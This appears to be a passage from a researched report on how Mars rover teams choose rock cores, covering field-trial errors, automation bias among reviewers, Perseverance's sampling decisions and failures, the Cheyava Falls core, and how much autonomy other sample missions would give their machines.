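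| Some white, rounded lumps were not carbonate, but the team could not identify them | They were tuff, a rock made of volcanic ash |
| Green mudstone was the best place to look for preserved organic matter | The lake mudstones held no more organic carbon than the sandstones and conglomerates |

The remote team correctly interpreted the site's overall history but was wrong about its favourite rock. Its reasoning was sensible, because fine-grained rocks that form in water with little oxygen often preserve organic matter well, and the green colour and chemistry suggested such conditions. But every sample from the site had very little organic carbon, roughly a hundredth of what geologists would call organic-rich. Volcanic ash may have diluted the mud, later changes may have destroyed the carbon, or there may never have been much. The rover could drill only 50 millimetres deep, so the samples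 were also weathered.

Other reviewers looking at the same data would probably have made the team's mistake and approved the choice. Reviewers on Earth can confirm that a rock is green mudstone, as the software reported, and that green mudstone meets the approved criteria, but laboratory analysis is needed to establish whether rocks that meet those criteria contain organic carbon.

The team's other difficulties came from its view of the site. Larger outcrops of the tuff, which would have been easier to identify, stood less than ten metres beyond the rover's route, on ground it couldn't cross. Veins of gypsum lay several centimetres below the surface, deeper than the one centimetre that Perseverance grinds. When the scientists visited, they found they had misjudged the site's scale, although they knew the scale of the pictures and had software for viewing the terrain.

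During the 2016 trial, a second group did the same task on foot. *Geological Evaluation of the MSRAD Field Site by a Human Field Party* (Beaty, Hipkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the task, in which geologists had one day to find the sample with the most organic carbon in an area 200 metres square. They worked out the basic order of the rock layers in 15 minutes and found a distinctive "marker" bed that the remote team had missed. The researchers estimate that the geologists were about 50 times as efficient as the remote team. The comparison covers one day at one simple site, so the figure could be quite different elsewhere.

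The results also support a strategy called "walkabout", in which a rover first surveys an area and then returns to the best places. The strategy would help reviewers too, because they could judge a rock after seeing what else was available.

Earlier trials produced a similar pattern. In 1999 a remote team used a rover named Marsokhod to study Silver Lake, in California. *Geological analysis of the Silver Lake Marsokhod field test* (Grin, Reagan and colleagues, 2001) reports that the team interpreted the climate, geology and biology relatively accurately. Its few mistakes came from the scientists' expectations about what they would find, pictures without enough detail, a poor understanding of the site's shape, and misread infrared data. Early decisions and mechanical problems kept the rover in one small area for the first five days.

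A status report published by SpaceRef describes a blind comparison between a remote team's analysis and laboratory results from drilled material. The team correctly identified the iron minerals and the layers, and got most of the geological history right. The clay-rich zones held 0.23% organic carbon by weight, and the iron-rich material held less than 0.05%. Preferring clay would have worked there, although it failed at CanMars.

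The remote teams did much better at naming minerals and reconstructing a site's history than at predicting which rock holds organic carbon. A mission therefore needs a separate error estimate for each kind of judgment its reviewers make, rather than one average.

### Counting the reviewers' errors

One way to make such an estimate is to break a team's conclusions into statements that can each be checked. *Comparing different methods for assessing ground truth of rover data analysis* (Thomas, Ukstins Peate and colleagues, 2007) describes how researchers did this after a 2005 rover trial in the Atacama Desert. They reduced the team's daily summaries to 1,082 factual statements, and an independent scientist went to the desert to check them. They also had the mission scientists visit the site and evaluate their own work, and separately investigated why conclusions from the control room differed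 from those in the field.

The independent scientist's check gave sensitive, quantitative results but lacked the context the team had built up during the mission. The mission scientists had that context, but their evaluations were less clear and consistent. Looking for the causes of the differences was informative but slow and expensive. Thomas and colleagues recommend using all three methods.

Nobody can visit the site on Mars, but a mission can adapt the method. A scientist from outside the planning team could check a list of statements such as "target 14 is outcrop" against data that arrived later. The planning team could then explain the context, and a small group could investigate only the most serious disagreements, which would take far less work than investigating every error.

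### Deference to the software

Reviewers may also miss errors because the software has already given them an answer. Researchers call this automation bias, and some of the clearest evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

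A rover team has more time than a radiologist and discusses its decisions in a group, so the effect may be smaller. But the team also works to a deadline, and good software makes few errors, which makes them harder to notice. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

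Deference also makes the December drives harder to interpret. The drivers made few changes to Claude's routes, which could mean that the routes were good or that the drivers accepted them too readily. The drives were safe, which favours the first explanation. A stronger test would have some drivers plan the same route before seeing Claude's version.

### Comparing the remedies

A mission can make its reviewers more reliable in several ways, which work against different kinds of error.

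| Remedy | What it can expose | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the software's answer | Deference | A few minutes per scene | Mistakes that people and software share |
| An independent instrument | Misleading readings | Rover time, and sometimes another sol | A correctly identified rock that is a poor choice |
| An assigned dissenter | Assumptions nobody has questioned | One person's time | Anything absent from the data |
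| Seeded errors | Careless or tired reviewing | Preparing realistic errors | Kinds of error that nobody thought to include |

In **judging first**, the reviewer marks the best rocks in the plain picture before seeing the software's picks. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. As a group, the three methods reduced overreliance compared with showing people the advice and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a busy team may be tempted to drop the practice. Judging first is practical for 30 picks but not for 2,000 candidates. It is most worth the time when a choice could lead to grinding or drilling.

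The best remedy for an uncertain identification is to use a second instrument that doesn't fail in the same way as the first. At CanMars, the infrared and Raman instruments, which identify minerals from how they reflect or scatter light, complemented each other well in the clay-rich rocks. Together, the instruments ruled out carbonate in the white lumps but couldn't show that the lumps were tuff. The X-ray instrument couldn't detect sodium, which made it hard for the team to find evidence of salty water.

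A team can **assign a dissenter** to argue that the software, or the team itself, is wrong. This might help because the scientists' expectations caused some of their errors at Silver Lake. But Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* that people playing the role stimulated a group's thinking less than someone who sincerely disagreed. A dissenter would probably do better with a real basis for disagreement, such as time alone with the original pictures before hearing the team's theory. Teams can also test their own theories. The CanMars scientists considered an ancient inland sea as one explanation of the site, then rejected it because they found no halite and the sandstones had the shape of river deposits.

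**Seeding errors.** Someone secretly adds known mistakes to the set under review, such as patches of soil labelled as outcrop. This shows what share of errors the reviewers catch, which the other remedies don't measure directly. Suppose reviewers find 14 of 20 seeded errors and seven real ones. They appear to catch 70% of errors, so the real total is probably about 7/0.7, or ten, with three still undiscovered. Twenty seeds give only a rough estimate. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which would put the real total between about eight and fifteen.

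The estimate also assumes that the seeded mistakes are as hard to notice as the real ones, so copies of errors from earlier drives are better than invented ones. The team should seed mistakes only in after-the-fact audits and remove them before anyone uses the results, because a false label that reached the planners could send the rover to the wrong rock.

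## Deciding to drill, seal and keep a core

If an audit finds a bad laser target, the rover can fire at another rock. Nobody can change the contents of a sealed tube, so people have to catch mistakes about a core before the rover seals it. Perseverance's team has several chances to do this, and has used all of them.

### Who approves a core

Most of the decision to take a core builds up over months of planning, and no single person approves it on the spot. *Evolution of the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover's Strategic Planning Process* (Sun, Sholes and colleagues, 2024) describes the levels of this planning. Project managers and lead scientists choose which regions the rover will explore and give each a rough number of samples. A campaign plan then sets out which places to visit, which types of rock to collect there, and where new data might change the route. Weekly and daily planning turn the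 campaign plan into commands, and the science team makes the final choice of rock once it has seen the data.

The number of samples is a guide, and the team has departed from it in every campaign so far reported.

| Campaign | Tubes planned | Tubes filled | Sols planned for sampling | Sols used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crater floor | 8 | 9, including the empty one from Roubion | 44 | 57 |
| Fan front | 6 | 9 | 31 | 60 |
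| Upper fan | 4 | 3 | 32 | 46 |

Sampling took about 50% longer than planned, mostly because of faults and rocks that were difficult to sample. The team now allows 8 to 10 sols for a single core. It used to allow 11 or 12 for two cores from the same rock, so the second core added only one to four sols. The rover spends most of the time reaching, grinding, studying and documenting the rock, which it has to do even for one core.

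Before sealing a core, the team has to complete a fixed set of observations called the Standardized Observation Protocol, or "STOP list". According to Herd and colleagues, the list requires pictures at several scales, an analysis of the outcrop's chemistry and minerals, and detailed maps of the elements, minerals and possible organic matter in a nearby patch of rock that the rover has ground down. After drilling, the instruments also examine the hole, according to NASA's *Kicking off the Sampling Sol Path at Citadelle*.

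All of this goes into a dossier for the sample, along with the rover's position and the temperature at the time. Within three weeks, scientists also write an initial report explaining why the team took the core and how it interpreted the rock at that point. The report comes too late to prevent a poor choice, but it records what the team believed before it learned more, which an auditor would need to tell a reasonable mistake from a careless one.

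### Where the team can still stop

| Point in the work | What the team can still do | An example |
|---|---|---|
| After looking at the site | Drive on | At Foel Drygarn, data from orbit had suggested hydrated silica. The rover found none and left without a sample |
| After trying to grind | Find another rock | At Sunset Hill and Hogwallow Flats the rocks broke and left no flat surface for the instruments |
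| After studying the ground patch | Keep the data and take no core | Garde and Montpezat, on the crater floor |
| During drilling | Give up, or change the bit | A boulder named Mount Meeker was too hard to core |
| With the core in an open tube | Tip it out | The team discarded a core in January 2022 |
| After sealing | Decide only where to put the tube and whether to bring it home | The backup depot at Three Forks |

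The team often grinds a patch of rock without going on to drill a core. By June 2026 the rover had ground 62 patches and collected 27 cores, according to Next Wave Wire's *NASA’s Mars Rover Nears Marathon Mark, But Crucial Samples Remain Stranded* (2026). Seven of those were second cores from rocks already sampled, so the rover had cored 20 rocks, about one for every three patches.

Deciding against a core is usually reversible. In 2022 the team examined a site named Enchanted Lake and chose not to sample it, which SciTechDaily reported as a tough decision. Months later, the scientists suspected that its rocks belonged to the same layer as some they had since seen elsewhere, so the rover returned to Enchanted Lake and took two cores. With Mount Meeker, too, the team only postponed its plan to sample a boulder until the next campaign. It still wanted one because floods might have carried it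 in from far outside the crater.

People still review the collection as a set after the cores are sealed. Czaja (2023) reports on a September 2022 workshop where scientists assessed whether the samples collected by then were worth returning, and whether the proposed depot would be worth returning by itself. A review like this can show which types of rock are missing while there are still tubes to fill, but it can't replace a core that is already sealed.

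### The empty tube of August 2021

The rover's first attempt to collect a core was also the most automated. On sol 164 (August 6, 2021), the team commanded it to drill the rock Roubion, move the tube inside its body, measure the contents, seal the tube and store it, all in one sol and without pausing for people to step in.

According to NASA's *Assessing Perseverance's First Sample Attempt*, by Louise Jandura, the chief engineer for sampling, more than 90 engineers and scientists met online at 2 a.m. California time to see the first data. The data showed that the drill had reached its full depth of 7 centimetres, and a picture showed a neat hole surrounded by cuttings. About six hours later, more data confirmed that the rover had sealed and stored the tube, and the team was elated. Then the volume measurement showed that the probe the rover pushes into each tube had met no resistance, and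 a picture confirmed that the tube was empty.

The team suspected the rock first. Jennifer Trosper, the project manager, thought that it had probably not reacted to drilling as expected and that a hardware fault was less likely, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Team Assessing First Mars Sampling Attempt*. The engineers spent two days testing this explanation against the alternatives:

- **A faulty drill.** They compared the drill's readings with those from more than 100 cores cut in test rocks on Earth, and found nothing unusual.
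- **A dropped core.** They searched pictures of the ground wherever the arm had carried the tube, and found no core or pieces of one.
- **A crumbling rock.** They photographed the hole with the close-up camera and measured its depth. Some material lay at the bottom, and the rest was probably in the pile of cuttings.

The mission team concluded that the rock had broken into powder and small fragments that the tube couldn't hold. NASA's *Roubion* describes the rock as a weathered paving stone.

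The team changed its procedure. At the next site, it first ground the rock and used the instruments to judge whether a core was likely to hold together, as NASA explained at the time. It also added sols to the plan so that people could confirm that a core was in the tube before the rover sealed it. After nine rounds of sampling, the team trusted the equipment more and cut back on the steps that had to wait for people on Earth.

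Every part of the rover worked as commanded, but the commands were mistaken because they had it seal the tube whatever the probe found. A single condition, such as "do not seal if the probe meets no resistance", would presumably have saved the tube without any AI, though a rule like this could not detect the wrong rock in a full tube. Stopping by mistake loses the mission a sol, whereas sealing by mistake could waste a tube. A mission can therefore let software stop the rover well before anyone trusts it to go ahead.

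The tube still has some use, and NASA lists it as an atmospheric sample. Herd and colleagues estimate that it holds about 4.9 micromoles of Martian air, roughly a quarter of the 19 micromoles that an early study for the return mission set as the minimum useful amount. The rest would have to come from the air trapped above the rock in other tubes.

### Cores that the team threw away or left open

The team can still discard a core while its tube is open. It first did so in January 2022, after pebbles got stuck in the carousel that holds the drill bits while a core from the rock Issole was in the drill. Clearing the pebbles took weeks. By then the core might have been contaminated or lost some of its gases and water, so the scientists decided to discard it. The rover tilted the tube about 9 degrees below horizontal and rotated the drill, but only a little rock fell out. It then held the tube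 upright over Issole, and some rock still stayed inside. NASA reports that pictures from January 20 showed the rover had expelled the rest. Collecting the pair of cores took 54 sols instead of 11.

Two other cores stayed open because of faults. In October 2022, the seal for a core named Mageik met too much resistance and stuck in its dispenser. The rover detected this by itself and safely stored the open tube, according to NASA. Sealing it took another 40 sols, and the team refused to collect its first soil sample until then.

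The second, in early 2025, was Green Gardens, a core rich in serpentine, a mineral that forms when water alters certain rocks. In *Sealing the Deal*, Rice describes three options the team considered when the seal repeatedly failed. The rover could stay and keep trying, drive on and try along the way, or dump the core and drill another. The scientists chose to drive on, accepting that the core would be exposed to Martian conditions for an unknown time. The seal worked after almost two weeks.

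The team has since left tubes open on purpose. NASA's list gives no sealing date for two cores from 2025, Bell Island and Gallants, and doesn't say why. In a May 2025 JPL announcement about the rover's work at an area named Krokodillen, Katie Stack Morgan, then the acting project scientist, said the team would leave a few filled tubes unsealed, including Bell Island's, because few empty ones remained and the rover had a long way to go. If the rover finds a better rock, it can empty one of these tubes and reuse it. The engineers had first considered the risks of contamination. They thought dirt was very unlikely to get into an open tube, and they considered it a minor concern that crumbs of an old core might touch a new one.

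Gallants looks like the easier one to give up because, at 1.9 centimetres, it is the shortest rock core on the list. Many of the others are about 6 centimetres long.

If the tube is still open, a wrong choice wastes the sols spent on the core and adds some wear to the drill, but the tube can be reused. This applies to only two tubes, and replacing a core means discarding a rock that the rover may have left kilometres behind. Leaving a tube open may also harm the core. The loss of gases was one reason for discarding the core from Issole after a few weeks, and the Bell Island core has been open for over a year. Exposure matters little for dating the minerals, but more for measuring the water in them.

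Leaving tubes open only slightly strengthens the case for letting software choose. Under the break-even rule, cutting the loss from a wrong core from 1 to 0.3 lowers the accuracy the rover needs from 95% to about 92%. The drop is small because the rover can still wait for people to decide.

### How many tubes remain

Singita brings the number of filled sample tubes to 31 out of 38. That leaves seven to fill, or fewer if any have become unusable. Some reports count 33 samples before Singita because they include three of the five witness tubes.

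Seven tubes may be enough for now. NASA's *2026 Planetary Mission Senior Review* (2026), an assessment by independent scientists, considered three plans for the two years from October 2026, which would collect four, three or two more types of rock, depending on the budget. Singita presumably counts as the first, and Stahl reports that the team wants two more samples from the same region. Even the most ambitious plan would leave up to four tubes empty, unless the team went back to taking cores in pairs. Over that period, time and staff will limit the collection more than tubes will. Tubes would run short again if the mission lasted much longer, and Ken Farley, the deputy project scientist, says the rover's power supply could last at least another decade.

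Staff cuts would also affect the quality of each choice. The cheapest plan would leave only 12 planning shifts dedicated to science at particular stops, compared with 61 in the most expensive, and would eliminate the dossiers and initial reports. The rover could still fill tubes, but a scientist who opened one decades later would have a much poorer record of where the rock came from and why the team chose it.

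### Cheyava Falls as a test of judgement

In July 2024, the Perseverance team noticed an arrowhead-shaped rock about a metre long in Neretva Vallis, an ancient river valley that once fed the crater's lake. White veins of calcium sulfate ran through it, and between them the reddish mudstone had pale spots a few millimetres wide with dark rims. On Earth, spots like these can form when chemical reactions in the rock change its iron, and microbes can live off the energy from such reactions. The team named the rock Cheyava Falls and took a core from it, called Sapphire Canyon.

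Several instruments then produced consistent evidence about what was in the rock. The cameras showed the spots and the fine layers of mud. PIXL found iron and phosphorus in the dark rims, probably as vivianite, and iron and sulfur in the paler centres, probably as greigite. SHERLOC found signs of organic carbon in the same mudstone. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, Joel Hurowitz of Stony Brook University and his colleagues argued that, after the mud settled, the organic matter took part in low-temperature reactions that produced the two minerals. None of the instruments could show what had driven those reactions.

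The minerals may still have formed without life. Organic matter from meteorites or from ordinary chemistry can convert iron to the form in vivianite without microbes, even at low temperatures. The greigite is harder to explain this way, because turning sulfate into sulfide without life normally takes temperatures well above 100°C. In 2024 the team considered heating a serious possibility because the veins also contained olivine, which usually comes from molten rock. The *Nature* paper found no sign that the mudstone had been heated that much. But the sulfide could have come from somewhere else, or a slow reaction that nobody has studied could have produced it. The paper concluded that settling the question would require studying the core in laboratories on Earth.

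Before drilling, the team had to decide whether the core was likely to help answer an important question, not which explanation of the rock was right. A rock with two good competing explanations helps more than one that is already understood.

#### Could software have picked it?

AEGIS might have aimed its laser at Cheyava Falls, but not because of the rock's spots. The rock was outcrop, partly pale and fairly large, which fits the usual target profile. But the software measures the average brightness within a rock's outline and the shape of that outline, so it would have given the same score to a similar slab with no spots. From three metres away, each spot would cover only a few pixels of a full-resolution navigation picture.

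PIXL's phosphate rule could well have triggered longer measurements at some points in the dark rims, although the published rules from 2023 include none for iron sulfide. By then, people would already have chosen the rock and put the instrument on it. No software on the rover combines a texture, two minerals, organic carbon and the history of a river valley into one judgement.

Engineers could now write a rule that looks for pale spots with dark rims, and it would have found Cheyava Falls. They know to look for those features only because people found them there first. Novelty software would have a better chance with a rock that nobody expected, but the versions tested on Curiosity's pictures compared the brightness and shape of whole outlines, so they might have overlooked details this small. Software would be more useful for searching the close-up pictures after they reach Earth and flagging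 unusual textures for a geologist.

Experts can disagree about such a rock even when they have all the data. One of the three plans in the senior review would take the rover back to Malgosa Crest, in the same valley, where greenish spots might also be signs of life. The panel listed the return as both a major strength and a major weakness of the plan. It considered the return a unique chance to collect a second possible biosignature, since there was no mission to fetch the samples, but the rover had already measured the spots and the panel thought more measurements were unlikely to show whether life had made them. It strongly preferred a different route through older and more varied rocks. The disagreement came from weighing a known target against unexplored ground, not from an error in the data, and it is hard to see what answer software should be trained to treat as correct.

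### Organic molecules or cerium

The team has also had to revise its view of rocks it had already sealed. SHERLOC shines an ultraviolet laser at a rock and records two kinds of light that come back. One is luminescence, a glow that many substances give off. The other is Raman scattering, a much weaker signal whose pattern depends on the bonds between atoms and so identifies a substance more reliably.

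SHERLOC recorded a strong glow with two close peaks on the pale, sulfate-rich rocks of the fan front, especially in veins and grains of calcium sulfate. Scientists at first attributed it to organic molecules with one or two rings of carbon atoms, which glow at similar wavelengths. But cerium, a metal that can replace some of the calcium in these minerals, also produces two close peaks, because its electrons can drop to either of two slightly different energy levels. Herd and colleagues now consider cerium the best explanation. SHERLOC found no Raman signal from organic carbon at any of these outcrops. In other rocks, the glow appeared mainly where there were phosphate minerals, which also take up cerium readily.

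The dispute is not fully settled. In the soil that the rover sampled, SHERLOC recorded three patterns of glow that fit rare earth elements or defects in silica, but Herd and colleagues write that they can't exclude an organic source. SHERLOC is also not very sensitive to organic carbon, so the lack of a Raman signal doesn't rule it out. PIXL can't check this by measuring the cerium directly, because its measurements are too short to detect cerium at the expected levels. A laboratory could measure both the cerium and the organic molecules in one small piece of a core.

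SHERLOC's reading was accurate, but scientists changed their minds about what the glow meant. Repeating the measurement on Mars would not have helped, because SHERLOC would have recorded the same glow each time. Checking the result with software trained on the first interpretation would not have helped either.

The cores from those rocks are still worth having, because there were reasons to collect them besides the glow. The campaign plan already included two cores of fine-grained, clay-rich rock, which is more likely to preserve organic matter, and two of coarser rock that could help to date the river and lake. If the glow had been the only reason for a core, its reinterpretation would have meant that a tube had been wasted. Before approving a core, a team could ask whether it would still want the rock if the most exciting measurement turned out to be wrong.

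The evidence from Cheyava Falls is stronger on this point because it includes a Raman signal typical of organic carbon, which cerium's glow can't explain. The signal doesn't show where the carbon came from.

### Where Mars Sample Return stands

In January 2026 Congress stopped supporting the existing Mars Sample Return programme to bring the tubes to Earth, and as of August no mission to collect them had been approved, according to *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled* (Brown, 2026). The senior review also refers to the programme's "termination". Next Wave Wire reports that the budget closed the programme's office and set aside $110 million for future Mars missions, money that might pay for some of the technology a later attempt would need.

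Nine sample tubes and one witness tube lie on the ground at the Three Forks depot. The other 22 filled sample tubes, including Sapphire Canyon and Singita, are on the rover, so a later mission that visited only the depot would miss them.

As long as nobody retrieves the cores, scientists will have only the rover's own measurements. This strengthens the case for grinding and studying more patches of rock and being selective about drilling, because a patch produces results within days. But a poor core can still do harm, because a future retrieval mission would be easier to justify if the tubes held the right rocks. The senior review treats adding to the collection as a major strength of the extended mission, provided that someone eventually retrieves it.

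### What other missions would leave to the machine

Three other missions would collect material in different ways. China's Tianwen-3 comes closest to replacing the cancelled programme. Rosalind Franklin would analyse its samples on Mars, and Endurance, still a proposal, would carry lunar samples to astronauts.

| Mission | What it would collect | What the machine would do by itself | What people would decide |
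|---|---|---|---|
| Tianwen-3 (Mars) | At least 500 grams, from the surface and from up to 2 metres down | Land, carry out each sampling sequence and launch the samples | The landing site and probably most of the sampling points |
| Rosalind Franklin (Mars) | Small samples from up to 2 metres down, for study on board | Avoid hazards as it drives, and operate the drill | Where and how deep to drill |
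| Endurance (Moon) | About 100 kilograms from around a dozen sites | Most of the driving | Where to stop and what to collect |

Tianwen-3 is due to launch around 2028 and return its Mars samples by about 2031. In plans published in *Nature Astronomy* in 2025, its scientists describe a lander with a scoop and a deep drill, and a small drone that could fetch material from more than 100 metres away. They say much more about the equipment than about who will choose each spot. On China's Chang'e 5 mission to the Moon in 2020, people used the lander's pictures to plan where to scoop. The signal delay to Mars rules out working that quickly, but the lander stays in one place and its surroundings won't change overnight.

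The drone comes closest to needing its own judgement because it has to fly and land without help, but people could still choose a rock from pictures taken on one flight and send the drone to collect it on the next. The case for human choice is strong for the deep drill, because the lander can't move if the first hole is disappointing. Time could still run short, because the samples must leave Mars on schedule for the journey home. If faults used up most of the stay, scooping whatever was within reach would be better than leaving the container empty, and people could approve that fallback before launch.

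**Rosalind Franklin** won't send any samples to Earth, and its instruments use up part of each sample they study. European planners have based the main mission on 218 sols, with six full cycles of sampling and analysis and two sites where the rover would drill at a series of depths. That is about 27 sols per site, so waiting one more sol for a decision would use less than 4% of the time there. People will use ground-penetrating radar and other instruments to choose where to drill, because the material they want is underground. But the drill needs to react by itself if it jams or overheats, since waiting a sol could leave it stuck in the hole.

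Endurance has the longest route but the weakest case for choosing its own samples. With a working relay, people could look at the rocks, ask for another picture and approve a scoop within the hour. The rover would need autonomy mainly for driving.

None of the three has a good reason to let software choose its most valuable samples. In each case, people can respond before the chance to sample is gone, and saving a few hours or a sol doesn't justify the risk of wasting such scarce material. The random samples that Endurance's planners have discussed could be an exception. If the rover had spare containers, it could take small scoops of soil along its route without waiting for approval, and discard some later if it ran out of room.
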